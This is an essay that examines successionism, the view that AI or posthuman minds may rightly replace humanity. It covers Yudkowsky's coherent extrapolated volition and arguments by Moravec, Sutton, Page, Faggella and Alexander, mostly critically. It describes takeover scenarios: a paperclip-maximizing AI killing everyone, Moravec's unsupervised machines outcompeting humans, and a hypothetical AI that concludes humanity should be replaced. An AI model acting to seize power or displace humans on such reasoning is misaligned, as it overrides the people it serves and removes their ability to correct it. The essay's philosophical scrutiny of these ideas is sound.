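# Successionism and Idealized Reflection: Could Humanity, Thinking at Its Best, Endorse Its Own Replacement?

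## What do "succession" and "idealized reflection" mean?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, right or at least acceptable for artificial or posthuman minds to take humanity's place. Its defenders include computer scientists and technology executives, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) urges a new humanism to oppose them. A separate question is what goals engineers should give a very powerful AI. One proposal is that the AI should act on people's idealized reflection, meaning the thinking they would do with better information, more time and any improvements of character they would themselves approve of.

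Idealized reflection might lead to an endorsement of succession. Suppose engineers build an AI and tell it to work out what humanity would want on reflection, then bring that about. The AI models the minds of everyone alive, simulates how they would change through a great deal of learning and argument, and reports that humanity, thinking at its best, would want other minds to take its place. Nobody has built such an AI, and nobody knows whether one would reach that conclusion. But the proposal does not rule it out, and the engineers would have to decide whether the conclusion was a moral discovery or the result of a fault in the program.

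### Four things called succession

Much depends on what "take its place" means, because people use the word succession for at least four different events.

The most familiar form of succession is violent displacement. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) retells the stock example, in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. In a voluntary phasing out, people build intelligent machines, have fewer children, and dwindle over some generations until nobody remains. If each generation freely chooses this, nobody has to die early or suffer an attack.

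Gradual transformation has no such clear line between the old minds and the new, so there might be no day on which anyone could say that the replacement had happened. Torres, a philosopher and critic of successionism, imagines genetic engineering that produces a new species within a generation or two, with brains that connect to the internet and bodies that do not age. In this scenario, the last members of *Homo sapiens* then die out. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* describes the hopes behind such a future: lives that last centuries, new senses, and an average person who thinks faster and more deeply than Einstein.

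Lastly, humans might hand over power and live on. They could be as numerous as before, and perhaps more comfortable, while other minds made the important decisions. Torres compares these "legacy humans" to sheep in a pen or dogs in a house. A defender would reply that machines might govern more honestly than people do.

A person can accept one of these and oppose another. For example, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, an opinion piece in the magazine Mindplex, predicts that something smarter will replace today's humanity and describes the successors as grandchildren, but still says that the sudden extinction of people like its author should not happen.

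Whether gradual transformation replaces anybody depends on who "we" are. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, contrasts two philosophical accounts of personal identity. Animalism holds that each of us is a biological organism of the human species, which seems to exclude machines. The psychological approach holds that each of us is a mind, so an artificial mind could in principle be one of us. Writers on existential risk also disagree about who counts. Sauchelli quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we may give rise to, and Hilary Greaves, who sees no cause for concern in our descendants' evolving into a distinct species. Herman Cappelen and colleagues, however, count loss of autonomy as one way for humanity not to survive, so by their definition humanity would not survive a peaceful handover of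 power, even if nobody died. These disputes are partly about value. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the concept, argues that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, and so on what we value about human beings.

Torres defines terms that avoid some of this difficulty. Terminal extinction is the end of our species, and final extinction is the end of our species with no successors. A completed phasing out is therefore terminal but not final extinction, as is a transformation after which no *Homo sapiens* remain. So is the paperclip disaster, since the machine that killed us would outlive us. A handover of power is neither. Torres also defines normative extinction, in which we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. That is why the paperclip case is a disaster even for someone who does not mind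 terminal extinction as such. Torres claims that many of the people who warn most loudly about AI and extinction care only about the final and normative kinds. This is hard to establish for all of such a large and varied group, but the definitions do not depend on it.

Successionism is also easy to confuse with two neighbouring positions. One is the wish that there be no creatures like us at all, which Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* attributes to philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no successors. The other is the mere prediction that machines will supplant us. Torres's *Call for Abstracts* for a journal issue quotes Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", which could be true even if succession were a calamity. It also quotes Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who endorses the change by calling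 digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Endorsements of succession also vary in strength. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* contrasts the older idea that replacement might be desirable in itself with a newer one from Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who see artificial successors more as insurance, a way to pass on what is valuable in us if some other disaster were about to wipe us out. Someone who holds the newer view can want such successors to be available while hoping they are never needed.

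In practice, people tend to mix predicting replacement with endorsing it. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes ideologies that present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable, and suspects that they spread because they relieve the discomfort of people who build a technology they also fear. This explanation leaves open whether successionism is true, though Kulveit thinks it is false and dangerous. Yet he grants that a much wiser humanity might decide on some handover after reflection, which he considers very different from a handover that happens by default. Since even a firm opponent accepts that reflection could matter, it is important to say what reflection would consist of.

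### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, offered the best-known account of idealized reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who is choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him get what he wants.

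Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and he named box A only because he guessed wrong. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. He will later wish he had chosen differently if he gets A, but not if he gets B. Yudkowsky uses *decision* for what Fred actually picks and *volition* for what he would want if he were better informed. Extrapolating Fred's volition means starting from Fred as he is and predicting what he would choose with that better information.

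The diamond is an easy case because Fred will agree as soon as someone opens the boxes. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a well-intentioned AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and possibly a better brain. Different possible futures would produce different Freds, who would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Some of his present wishes still apply without all that. For example, he would not want anyone to turn a solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system is.

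Yudkowsky thinks friends should stop this sort of reasoning early. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people predict one another badly and are too tempted to run others' lives for those others' own good. He would let an AI go further, since it might predict people much better and would not share that evolved temptation. How much further is an important question if the AI concludes that humanity would endorse its own replacement, because that is far from anything most living people would say they want.

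### The formula, clause by clause

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idealization to everyone at once. It is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on whatever humanity's idealized wishes would have in common. He gives a verbal formula, which he calls poetic, and explains it phrase by phrase, starting with our wish if we "knew more". This phrase means that the extrapolation corrects false beliefs about matters of fact, as in the diamond example.

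"Thought faster" covers better thinking of every kind, including what a person could do with more neurons. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Given another week to think, that person would see and prefer a simple way to get the same banana with three ropes and a teddy bear.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" allows the extrapolation to change a person's goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and that someone has to stop him, but he has made this up because he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If the extrapolation reduces his hatred, as he hopes, the extrapolated Fred rejects the murder and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the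 murder is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

Yudkowsky's proposal relies heavily on his distinction between *human*, which is what we are, and *humane*, which is what we, being human, wish we were. Fred's hatred is human, and his wish to be rid of it is humane. Where the two conflict, CEV follows people's humane side, and their own wishes determine what counts as humane. Yudkowsky does not give the AI a list of good emotions to keep and bad ones to delete, because whoever wrote the list would be using a judgement that the extrapolation ought to find in everyone.

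The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the reflection is social. A person who thought everything through alone in a padded cell would turn out strange, so the AI has to model how people would argue with and influence one another as they matured. Yudkowsky supposes that our extrapolated wishes might still rule out some influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

Under the rest of the formula, the AI should act only where the extrapolations converge. Where humanity's future depends on choices people have not yet made, it should leave the options open. It should act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong, settled wish held by a few may outweigh a weak, confused one held by many, so this is not quite majority voting. The AI should also count only the desires that people would want it to count. Yudkowsky calls the procedure an initial dynamic, a first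 method for working out humanity's wishes that may later replace itself with a better one or with something else altogether.

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is plainer and more demanding. It defines CEV as what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, understood themselves perfectly, and had better control over their own minds. It also warns that CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. So CEV is best read as an ideal of what we ought to do with a superintelligence if we could give it any goal.

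### Where replacement divides the aims of CEV

Replacement brings Yudkowsky's aims for the design into conflict with one another. He wanted to "defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature". "Humans" meant the six billion people then alive, with their lives and liberties. "The future of humankind" meant trillions of lives or more, spread among the stars. He described humane nature with a long list that includes love, fairness and moral argument as well as naughtiness and juvenile mischief.

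Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to "encapsulate moral growth". He was born only a little too late to remember segregated buses in the United States, and he asks whether we too might look like barbarians to people in the near future. Keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school might turn out to be a crime. An AI that locked in the morals of 2004 would make such errors permanent. But he says a morally better future is guaranteed to contain things that appal us. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000, and even most abolitionists recoiling from interracial marriage. His examples of what might shock us include the end of private property and, in a case close to compulsory succession, a world that uploads everyone, copying their minds into computers, whether they like it or not.

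Horror at the AI's report therefore doesn't show whether the AI has made a mistake or identified moral progress. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. They would have needed a way to let their values change, but not at random, because a civilization's values can also drift, or its people can alter their own brains until they are blissful and want nothing else. Arbital's answer is to judge a change by how it came about, so a new moral belief counts as an improvement if it comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or gaining self-knowledge. None of these tests requires human beings to survive, so a wish to be replaced would pass if people came to it in one of these ways.

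The aim of defending humans would not prevent this, because Yudkowsky did not write it into the procedure as a fixed rule. He distrusted any list of principles that programmers might get wrong, and he thought an outside check, such as a Last Judge with the power to stop the AI, might or might not prove necessary. CEV itself protects humans through the wishes that the AI extrapolates, "including our wish to live". This looks like ample protection in nearly every scenario, since it is hard to think of a fact or an argument that would make people content to become paperclips. But in the case of the engineers and their report, the AI has found that the wish to remain did not survive reflection, or that some other wish outweighed it, so that wish no longer protects them.

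Succession could then achieve some of the three things Yudkowsky set out to defend without the others. Successors might be kinder and fairer than we are, closer to what we wish we were, and might fill the galaxies he hoped to see inhabited. Humane nature would flourish, but humans would be gone. His wording does not settle which aim should take priority. He writes that the key decisions belong to people now living, "ourselves creating and becoming the minds who rethink", but minds that we create need not be human. He also wants to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, but a free decision to hand over power would both exercise that control and end it. His concern is not limited to his own species, either. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares count themselves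 among those who could love whatever strange and alien minds humanity might one day build. They object to a rush towards superintelligence, which they think would ruin that hope.

The comparison with Fred is weakest here. Handing him box B is defensible partly because he will open it, find the diamond and be glad. Kulveit notes that most people today want their children to inherit the future. An AI that gave them successors instead would be relying on its own prediction that they would be satisfied. If the succession ended in terminal extinction, no human would be left to confirm or dispute that prediction. A handover of power would at least leave people who could call it a mistake, though they might be unable to reverse it.

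## Why do Moravec, Sutton and others think machines may rightly succeed us?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, regards intelligent machines as our children, so he thinks that people who want their children to inherit the future could get their wish even if machines replace them. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), he argued that we should be willing to leave the world to these machines. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, makes the same comparison, but he also argues that succession is inevitable, whether or not we approve. Neither the claim that machines are our offspring nor the claim that succession is inevitable is enough to show that they ought to take our place.

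### Moravec's mind children

Most animals pass on almost everything through their genes. Humans also pass on a culture, which they keep in their brains, libraries and computers. In *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*, a page of passages from the earlier book, Moravec observes that this culture still needs living people, but that machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. He expects that machines will eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, which he calls a genetic takeover. Our DNA "will find itself out of a job", he writes, because culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

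Moravec thinks what matters about us would survive a machine takeover. When people die, their genes usually survive in their relatives, but much of what they learned, which a machine could preserve, is lost. He can therefore write that the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and still deny that this is oblivion. His argument depends on identifying humanity with what it knows and makes. Someone who cares mainly about particular people, and about there being more people later, would lose nearly everything they value in the takeover, even if machines preserved all human knowledge.

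In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and concludes that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". One of his reasons is safety. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with him for *Wired*, Moravec lists some of the disasters that might wipe out biological humans, including a huge shift in climate, an unstable sun, incurable diseases and a large comet. He thinks one of them will eventually be too much for us, and that only beings who can change themselves in the most fundamental way would survive it.

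Moravec expected robots to match human reasoning by about 2040, after earlier generations with roughly the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey, though his moral argument does not depend on the dates. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not arrived. He guessed that his new schedule was too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

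### The long retirement

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicts that life will be very pleasant for a while. He expects robot companies to make nearly everything and leave most people without jobs. He then expects voters to tax the companies to pay everyone a pension, and to gradually lower the retirement age until it reaches birth. He thinks this would suit us because our ancestors evolved as hunter-gatherers, who in a good location could live for several days on an afternoon's fishing.

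The robots would not have a vote. Engineers would build the law into the companies' software so that they wanted to obey it, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that broke it. Moravec has "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could make a robot that enjoyed its position. He compares such robots to worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers.

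In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expects the threat to humans to come from space. He proposes that people who want to turn themselves into machines should have to leave Earth, giving up their pensions, votes and legal standing as humans in exchange for enough money to settle elsewhere. There they would meet robot research divisions whose parent companies had gone bankrupt. Moravec calls both groups "Exes", for ex-humans and ex-companies. With no human voters to supervise them, the Exes would redesign themselves and compete for matter and energy, and any that fell behind would probably be "eaten". He adds that this may be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on Earth. He told Platt that humanity would not "last long under these conditions", although he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

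Moravec's forecast starts with a comfortable retirement for humanity and ends with something close to violent displacement, except for those who have transformed themselves in time. In the 1993 and 1994 essays, he says that humanity will have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view. Daniel Faggella later used "worthy successor" to mean a mind so valuable that humanity should willingly give way to it.

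Platt asked about the rights of people who don't want this. Moravec said that they would get used to it, and that nobody would force them, because the changes would arrive through the free market. People would choose to buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that seems to love them. But in the same conversation he said that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people". This second description fits his forecast better, because a family that buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to let an abandoned research division take over the planet a century later.

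Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice described Moravec's ideas as "horrific". Moravec told Platt that he did not consider the outcome a demise, since the robots would be "a continuation of us".

### Minsky's new brains and Page's accusation

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up Moravec's phrase in his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). His answer is "Yes, but they will be our children", and his argument starts from medicine. Doctors already replace worn-out hearts and joints, but they could not swap one brain for another without losing the person, because the knowledge and processes in a brain make up someone's identity. Minsky thinks engineers could eventually replace a brain with a machine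 that does the same job. They would need to copy only enough of what each part does to preserve its important effects on the other parts.

Minsky also thinks we would want better brains. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, reviewed experiments on memory and found that people learn and retain no more than about two bits of information per second. At that rate, a person who studied twelve hours a day for a hundred years would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. If we kept improving and replacing our brains, we would eventually be "making ourselves into machines", so Minsky sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace us, as if there were an "us" and a "them".

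This is a good answer for someone whose brain is replaced part by part, at least if a person is a mind rather than an organism. But Minsky also describes "mind-children" that engineers would build from scratch and that might think a million times faster than we do. He asks how many of them we should make and who should decide what they know. Such a mind would never have been one of us. If minds like this replaced people who had kept their old brains, there would be an "us" and a "them" after all.

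There might be many such people. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. He suspected that they secretly feared they did not deserve to live longer. An AI that extrapolated their wishes would have to work out whether he was right, or whether they had a different idea of a good life and would keep it however much they reflected.

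Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly went further and accused his friend Elon Musk of speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species that usually comes up in debates over the treatment of animals. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans* repeats a *New York Times* report that Page made the accusation at Musk's birthday party in 2015, because Musk preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts their quarrel at a party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Benzinga reports that Musk described the accusation to the psychologist Jordan Peterson and accepted the label.

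Musk is not a neutral witness, since he helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Page's company, and Fortune (2023) quotes him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page did not seem to take AI safety seriously enough. The book *Life 3.0* gives a separate account of Page's views. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay that draws on the book. According to the essay, Page holds that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that we should "let the best minds win". Whether preferring humanity is a prejudice is a separate, large question. But winning a contest would not show that a mind was best in any sense that matters morally, because a cruel mind, or one that felt nothing, could be very good at winning.

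### Sutton's four steps

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to get more reward. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks succession is inevitable. First, no government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they will go past the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans.

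Patel accepted all four steps. But the first describes how things are now, and the argument works only if it stays true until the other three have happened. People can affect whether it does, and Sutton wants them to keep it true. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says that in the politics of AI, as in the politics of people, we should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation. He may well be right, since a world authority strong enough to forbid superintelligence could be terrible. But if people could create such an authority and decide not to, succession would result partly from their decision.

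The fourth step is the most important. The history of our species gives it some support, since humans have far more power over chimpanzees than the reverse, and intelligence is a large part of the reason. Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely linked, and the cleverest people seldom rule. Moravec's forecast also includes a possible exception, because his superintelligent companies obey human voters for decades. If engineers could build such companies, a machine could be far more intelligent than people without trying to take power from them.

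Sutton could reply that this only has to fail once. In a world with no one in charge, somebody will sooner or later build a machine that does want power, or lose track of one that used to be obedient, as happens in Moravec's story. This is a serious reply, but it is about what happens eventually, and people could remain in control for centuries before then. It also leaves open which of Sutton's two kinds of successor we get, and someone who dreads rule by machines might be content with cleverer humans.

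### Why Sutton welcomes succession

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and he has separate reasons for encouraging people to "think positively" about it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so discovering how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. This is a reason to welcome the discovery, but scientists could understand intelligence completely without putting an artificial one in charge.

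Sutton also asks us to take "the point of view of the universe" rather than a human one. He sees four stages in its history: dust turned into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now living things are making designed minds. Plants and animals are replicators, which means they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. We can likewise have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. The makers of designed minds would understand them and could therefore change them much faster. Eventually AIs might design other AIs, with no need for replication. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this.

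But the universe has no point of view, and a later stage is not always better. Nobody was better off when dust became stars. If designed minds would be an improvement, it must be because of something about them, such as what they know or what their lives are like, and we can't learn that from their place in the sequence. Patel also worried that power might pass quickly to entities that we "don't fully understand". Sutton's description fits a future in which his second step has succeeded better than it fits AI systems that engineers train on data and then have to study to understand.

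Another of his reasons is that the world does not deserve much loyalty. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record is not especially good, so he is open to change. He also points out that most people have little control over governments or nuclear weapons. Patel replied that even a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution. Most people could still end up worse off, even though they have little power now.

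Sutton is more cautious about values and control than his talk of inevitability suggests. He warns against feeling entitled to have the future go our way because we were here first. He also finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one would like, since people want different things and would end up fighting over it. He would rather they worked on their own lives and families. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what true morality is. Sutton seemed to accept this, and added that it is very important to try to make change voluntary "rather than imposed".

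It is hard to see how succession could be both inevitable and voluntary for everyone, since those who refused it would get it too. Sutton might mean that people should be free to choose how they take part, for instance whether to become augmented. Even then, somebody would have to protect those who declined from much more powerful neighbours, and his argument for inevitability starts from the assumption that nobody can arrange such things for the whole world.

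### From inevitable to good

In the abstract of his talk, Sutton suggests that we can see AI as a great and unavoidable advance in the history of the universe, and that if we do, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This comes closer to saying that succession is good because it is inevitable, which he did not claim when talking to Patel.

Whether an event is unavoidable has no bearing on whether it is good. The sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, but being inevitable doesn't make that good. Successionists therefore need another premise about what makes a future good. Moravec appeals to the survival of human culture, while the philosopher Derek Shiller appeals to the well-being of the successors. Once they have such a premise, inevitability adds nothing to the argument, because if a future full of wise and happy machines would be good, it would be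 just as good if we could prevent it.

A successionist might reply that the inevitability of succession still changes what it makes sense to feel and do. Nobody can have a duty to prevent what cannot be prevented, and struggling against it might do harm if frightened governments seized control of AI and went to war over it. Both points seem right, but they only support accepting succession. Likewise, a patient may be wise to stop fighting an incurable illness without having any reason to be glad of it.

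Inevitability would greatly affect how people should prepare. Someone who knows they will die can still write a will and decide who should look after the children. Moravec says that keeping machines that will support us in retirement would take "advance planning and diligent maintenance", and he told Platt that designing these machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever does. Even if all four of Sutton's steps are true, people could affect what the successors care about, whether they leave the remaining humans in peace, and when succession happens. If it came in three hundred years instead of thirty, roughly ten more generations could live out their lives first.

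Being too sure of this argument is dangerous, however, because a company that believes its rivals will build superintelligence anyway has less reason to hold back, so the belief could help make itself true. If the argument has even a one in ten chance of being wrong, it might be worth a lot of effort to find out.

The belief that succession is inevitable could also mislead an AI trying to work out what humanity would want on reflection. Suppose that idealized people accepted Sutton's argument and asked for kind successors. They might prefer a future in which humans carried on, but think kind successors were the best they could get. An AI that took their answer as approval of replacement would then have misunderstood them. It would also have overlooked that an AI with the power to carry out humanity's considered wishes could act for the world as a whole, which Sutton claims in his first step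 that nobody can do. If engineers ever built such an AI, his argument that succession cannot be stopped would no longer apply.

### From children to heirs

The comparison with children is a strong argument against the idea that any future in which others surpass us must be a tragedy. Good parents often hope their children will outdo them, and don't expect to approve of everything their children come to value. Patel agreed with Sutton about this much. He thought it would be wrong to plan a son's career as president, but right to raise him to behave decently if he ever got the job.

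But kinship alone is a poor reason to hand over power. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Moravec's comparison includes more than kinship. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) calls the machines "children of our minds" on the understanding that they will learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Because human children share our nature, they have much of this in common with us before anyone teaches them anything. They are born able to feel pain and affection, and parents rarely have to wonder whether their children are conscious. Engineers could take none of this for granted in a machine.

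The likeness also may not last. Moravec forecasts that the machines in space will keep a set of basic principles that they seldom alter, which he calls both the DNA and the moral code of the world after biology. He expects Exes to stay fairly decent, because a good reputation is valuable to beings who live very long and remember everyone they have dealt with. But he says natural selection will determine which principles survive. A reputation for fair dealing helps with partners who have something to offer, and the humans still on Earth would have very little to offer.

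Children also live alongside their parents for decades, and their parents do not have to die to make room for them. Moravec told Platt that the robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct. But those adults die of other causes, and there are still human beings afterwards. In Moravec's story, the successors would use up the planet while people were living on it, and those people would have no human grandchildren. He replies that the robots might bring us back by tracing the movements of atoms backwards in time and simulating our whole civilization. Even if this were possible, it would be an odd thing to rely on, and a plan to recreate our civilization would not excuse destroying it.

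Even real children are not entitled to succeed their parents in the sense successionists need. They may inherit the house when their parents die, but they may not throw their parents out of it. Children can claim care from their parents, which makes the long retirement Moravec imagines for humanity look strange. If the machines are our children in a morally serious sense, it would be wrong to build some of them to enjoy servitude and keep them in bondage while we live off their work. If they are not, it is unclear why the other machines should inherit the Earth. Moravec could reply that the contented servants lose nothing they want, but few people would accept this from a parent who had designed a child to be a servant.

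Sutton's version has a different difficulty. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. If so, people who decline to see AIs as offspring are not mistaken, and the machines have no claim on them as kin. A successionist could answer that adoption is also a choice and still creates real obligations. This is true, and it might give us strong duties towards any artificial minds we created and chose to treat as family. But nobody thinks that adoptive parents' duty to raise a child requires them to disappear afterwards.

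The comparison works best if humanity phases itself out voluntarily. A couple without children may leave everything to someone they have come to love, and that person has a good claim to it. If people freely had fewer children over several generations, and the last of them left the world to minds they admired, those minds would be humanity's heirs in much the same way, because people had chosen them. The case for succession would then depend on whether people had good reasons for that choice, and on whether those who did not want to take part were free to go on having human children.

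## What would make a successor worth giving way to?

If people chose to leave the world to other minds, their best reason would be that those minds deserved it. Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, has devoted essays, interviews and conferences to this idea. He thinks people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less anything a human mind can, to create what he calls a worthy successor.

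### Faggella's definition

In a written definition quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella says a worthy successor exceeds all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". In another version, Faggella describes a mind so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

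These two versions could pick out different minds, because one is about how much a mind matters and the other is about how well it would rule. A newborn baby matters a great deal but couldn't run a country. A machine with no inner life might govern wisely without mattering in itself. Good judgement might be enough to justify giving a machine power over people who go on living, but if the machine is to exist instead of people, its own existence has to be worth something.

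The word "subsequently" also suggests that a mind has moral value because it is capable, intelligent and good at surviving. By that standard the paperclip machine would qualify, since it outwits and outlives everyone. Faggella can hardly mean this, because elsewhere he treats consciousness as central. He also wants a successor to have autopoiesis. In biology, the term means a living thing's ability to produce and maintain itself, but Faggella uses it for a mind's power to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value.

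In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel reported in Vox in May 2026 that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of her article, she says that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The guest list suggests that some people with influence over AI take the subject seriously, but it doesn't show how many agree with Faggella. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

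Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that now carries it. He said AI might carry the flame much further, and might have blissful experiences and kinds of moral value that we cannot imagine, and he asked if we shouldn't let it do so.

This is a good reason to want conscious machines, if engineers could make them, but a weaker reason for humanity to give way, because creating them would not in itself require humans to disappear. Humans would have to go only if both kinds of mind needed the same resources, and humans need only one of a great many stars. Faggella would probably base his reply on a prediction. He said on Sutner's podcast that humanity is likely to "fade out" soon after AGI arrives and that we won't have much control over this, though we might arrange "a nice way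 of bowing out". His project is therefore partly a plan for making the best of an outcome he already expects.

Faggella's definition also leaves open what could give one mind more moral value than eight billion people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers several possible grounds in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If moral standing depends on pleasure and pain, a machine that felt far more happiness than any human might count for far more. If it depends on rationality, as Kant thought, the machine would need a much greater capacity for things like abstract thought about duty. On a third view, humans are special because we can flourish in activities such as intimate friendship. A successor built to satisfy one of these views could fail the others completely. For example, a machine in permanent bliss might never think or form a friendship. Two people who both want a worthy successor could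 therefore be horrified by each other's design.

### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives a more concrete list in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He begins with an optimistic story in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, quarrel about politics, and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. His pessimistic story is the paperclip disaster, which leaves no art, philosophy or conscious beings. He expects something in between, which he could consider "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on which features it took from each story.

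Consciousness comes first on Alexander's list. He thinks its permanent disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. If nobody feels anything, nothing can go well or badly for anyone, so a galaxy full of machinery would be no better than one full of rock. The astronomer Martin Rees apparently attaches the same condition to his support for succession. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella sums up an interview in which Rees calls humanity a stepping stone to minds that will design their own successors. Rees thinks losing our species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance of a much more diverse future.

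We don't know whether intelligence brings consciousness with it. Alexander says that if we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few kinds of information processing produce it. He mentions *Blindsight*, Peter Watts's novel about highly intelligent aliens with no awareness. Evolution might have made us conscious because that was the easiest way to build a clever animal out of neurons, and engineers working with other materials might find a way to build intelligence without consciousness.

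Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if there were clearly many distinct individuals among them. He doesn't say why, but much of what people value requires at least two individuals, including love, justice and debate. A civilization with only one mind would also have nobody else to point out its mistakes. Millions of copies of the same AI model can already run at once, so having many AIs should be easy. It is less clear that the copies would differ enough to form a society, and Alexander thinks they might work together more like a hive than a nation.

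Containing many individuals seems less important than consciousness. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* asks whether a successor civilization has to contain billions of recognizable individuals, and it is hard to see why it must. A single enormous mind with a rich inner life would be a strange and perhaps lonely heir to humanity, but its existence could still be very valuable.

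The last group on the list is art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Intelligence will bring some of these, because they are useful for almost any purpose. Even a paperclip machine would study physics to build better paperclip factories, but it would presumably stop once it knew enough, whereas a curious person would keep asking questions. Art is even less certain to survive. Alexander suspects that people prize it to impress one another, and that music is a by-product of other features of the human brain. If so, an AI that engineers had optimized hard for a single goal might have no use for art or music. The poems and songs that AI systems produce today are poor evidence against this, because the systems learned from human work and produce more when people ask, and nobody knows what they would do without people to ask them.

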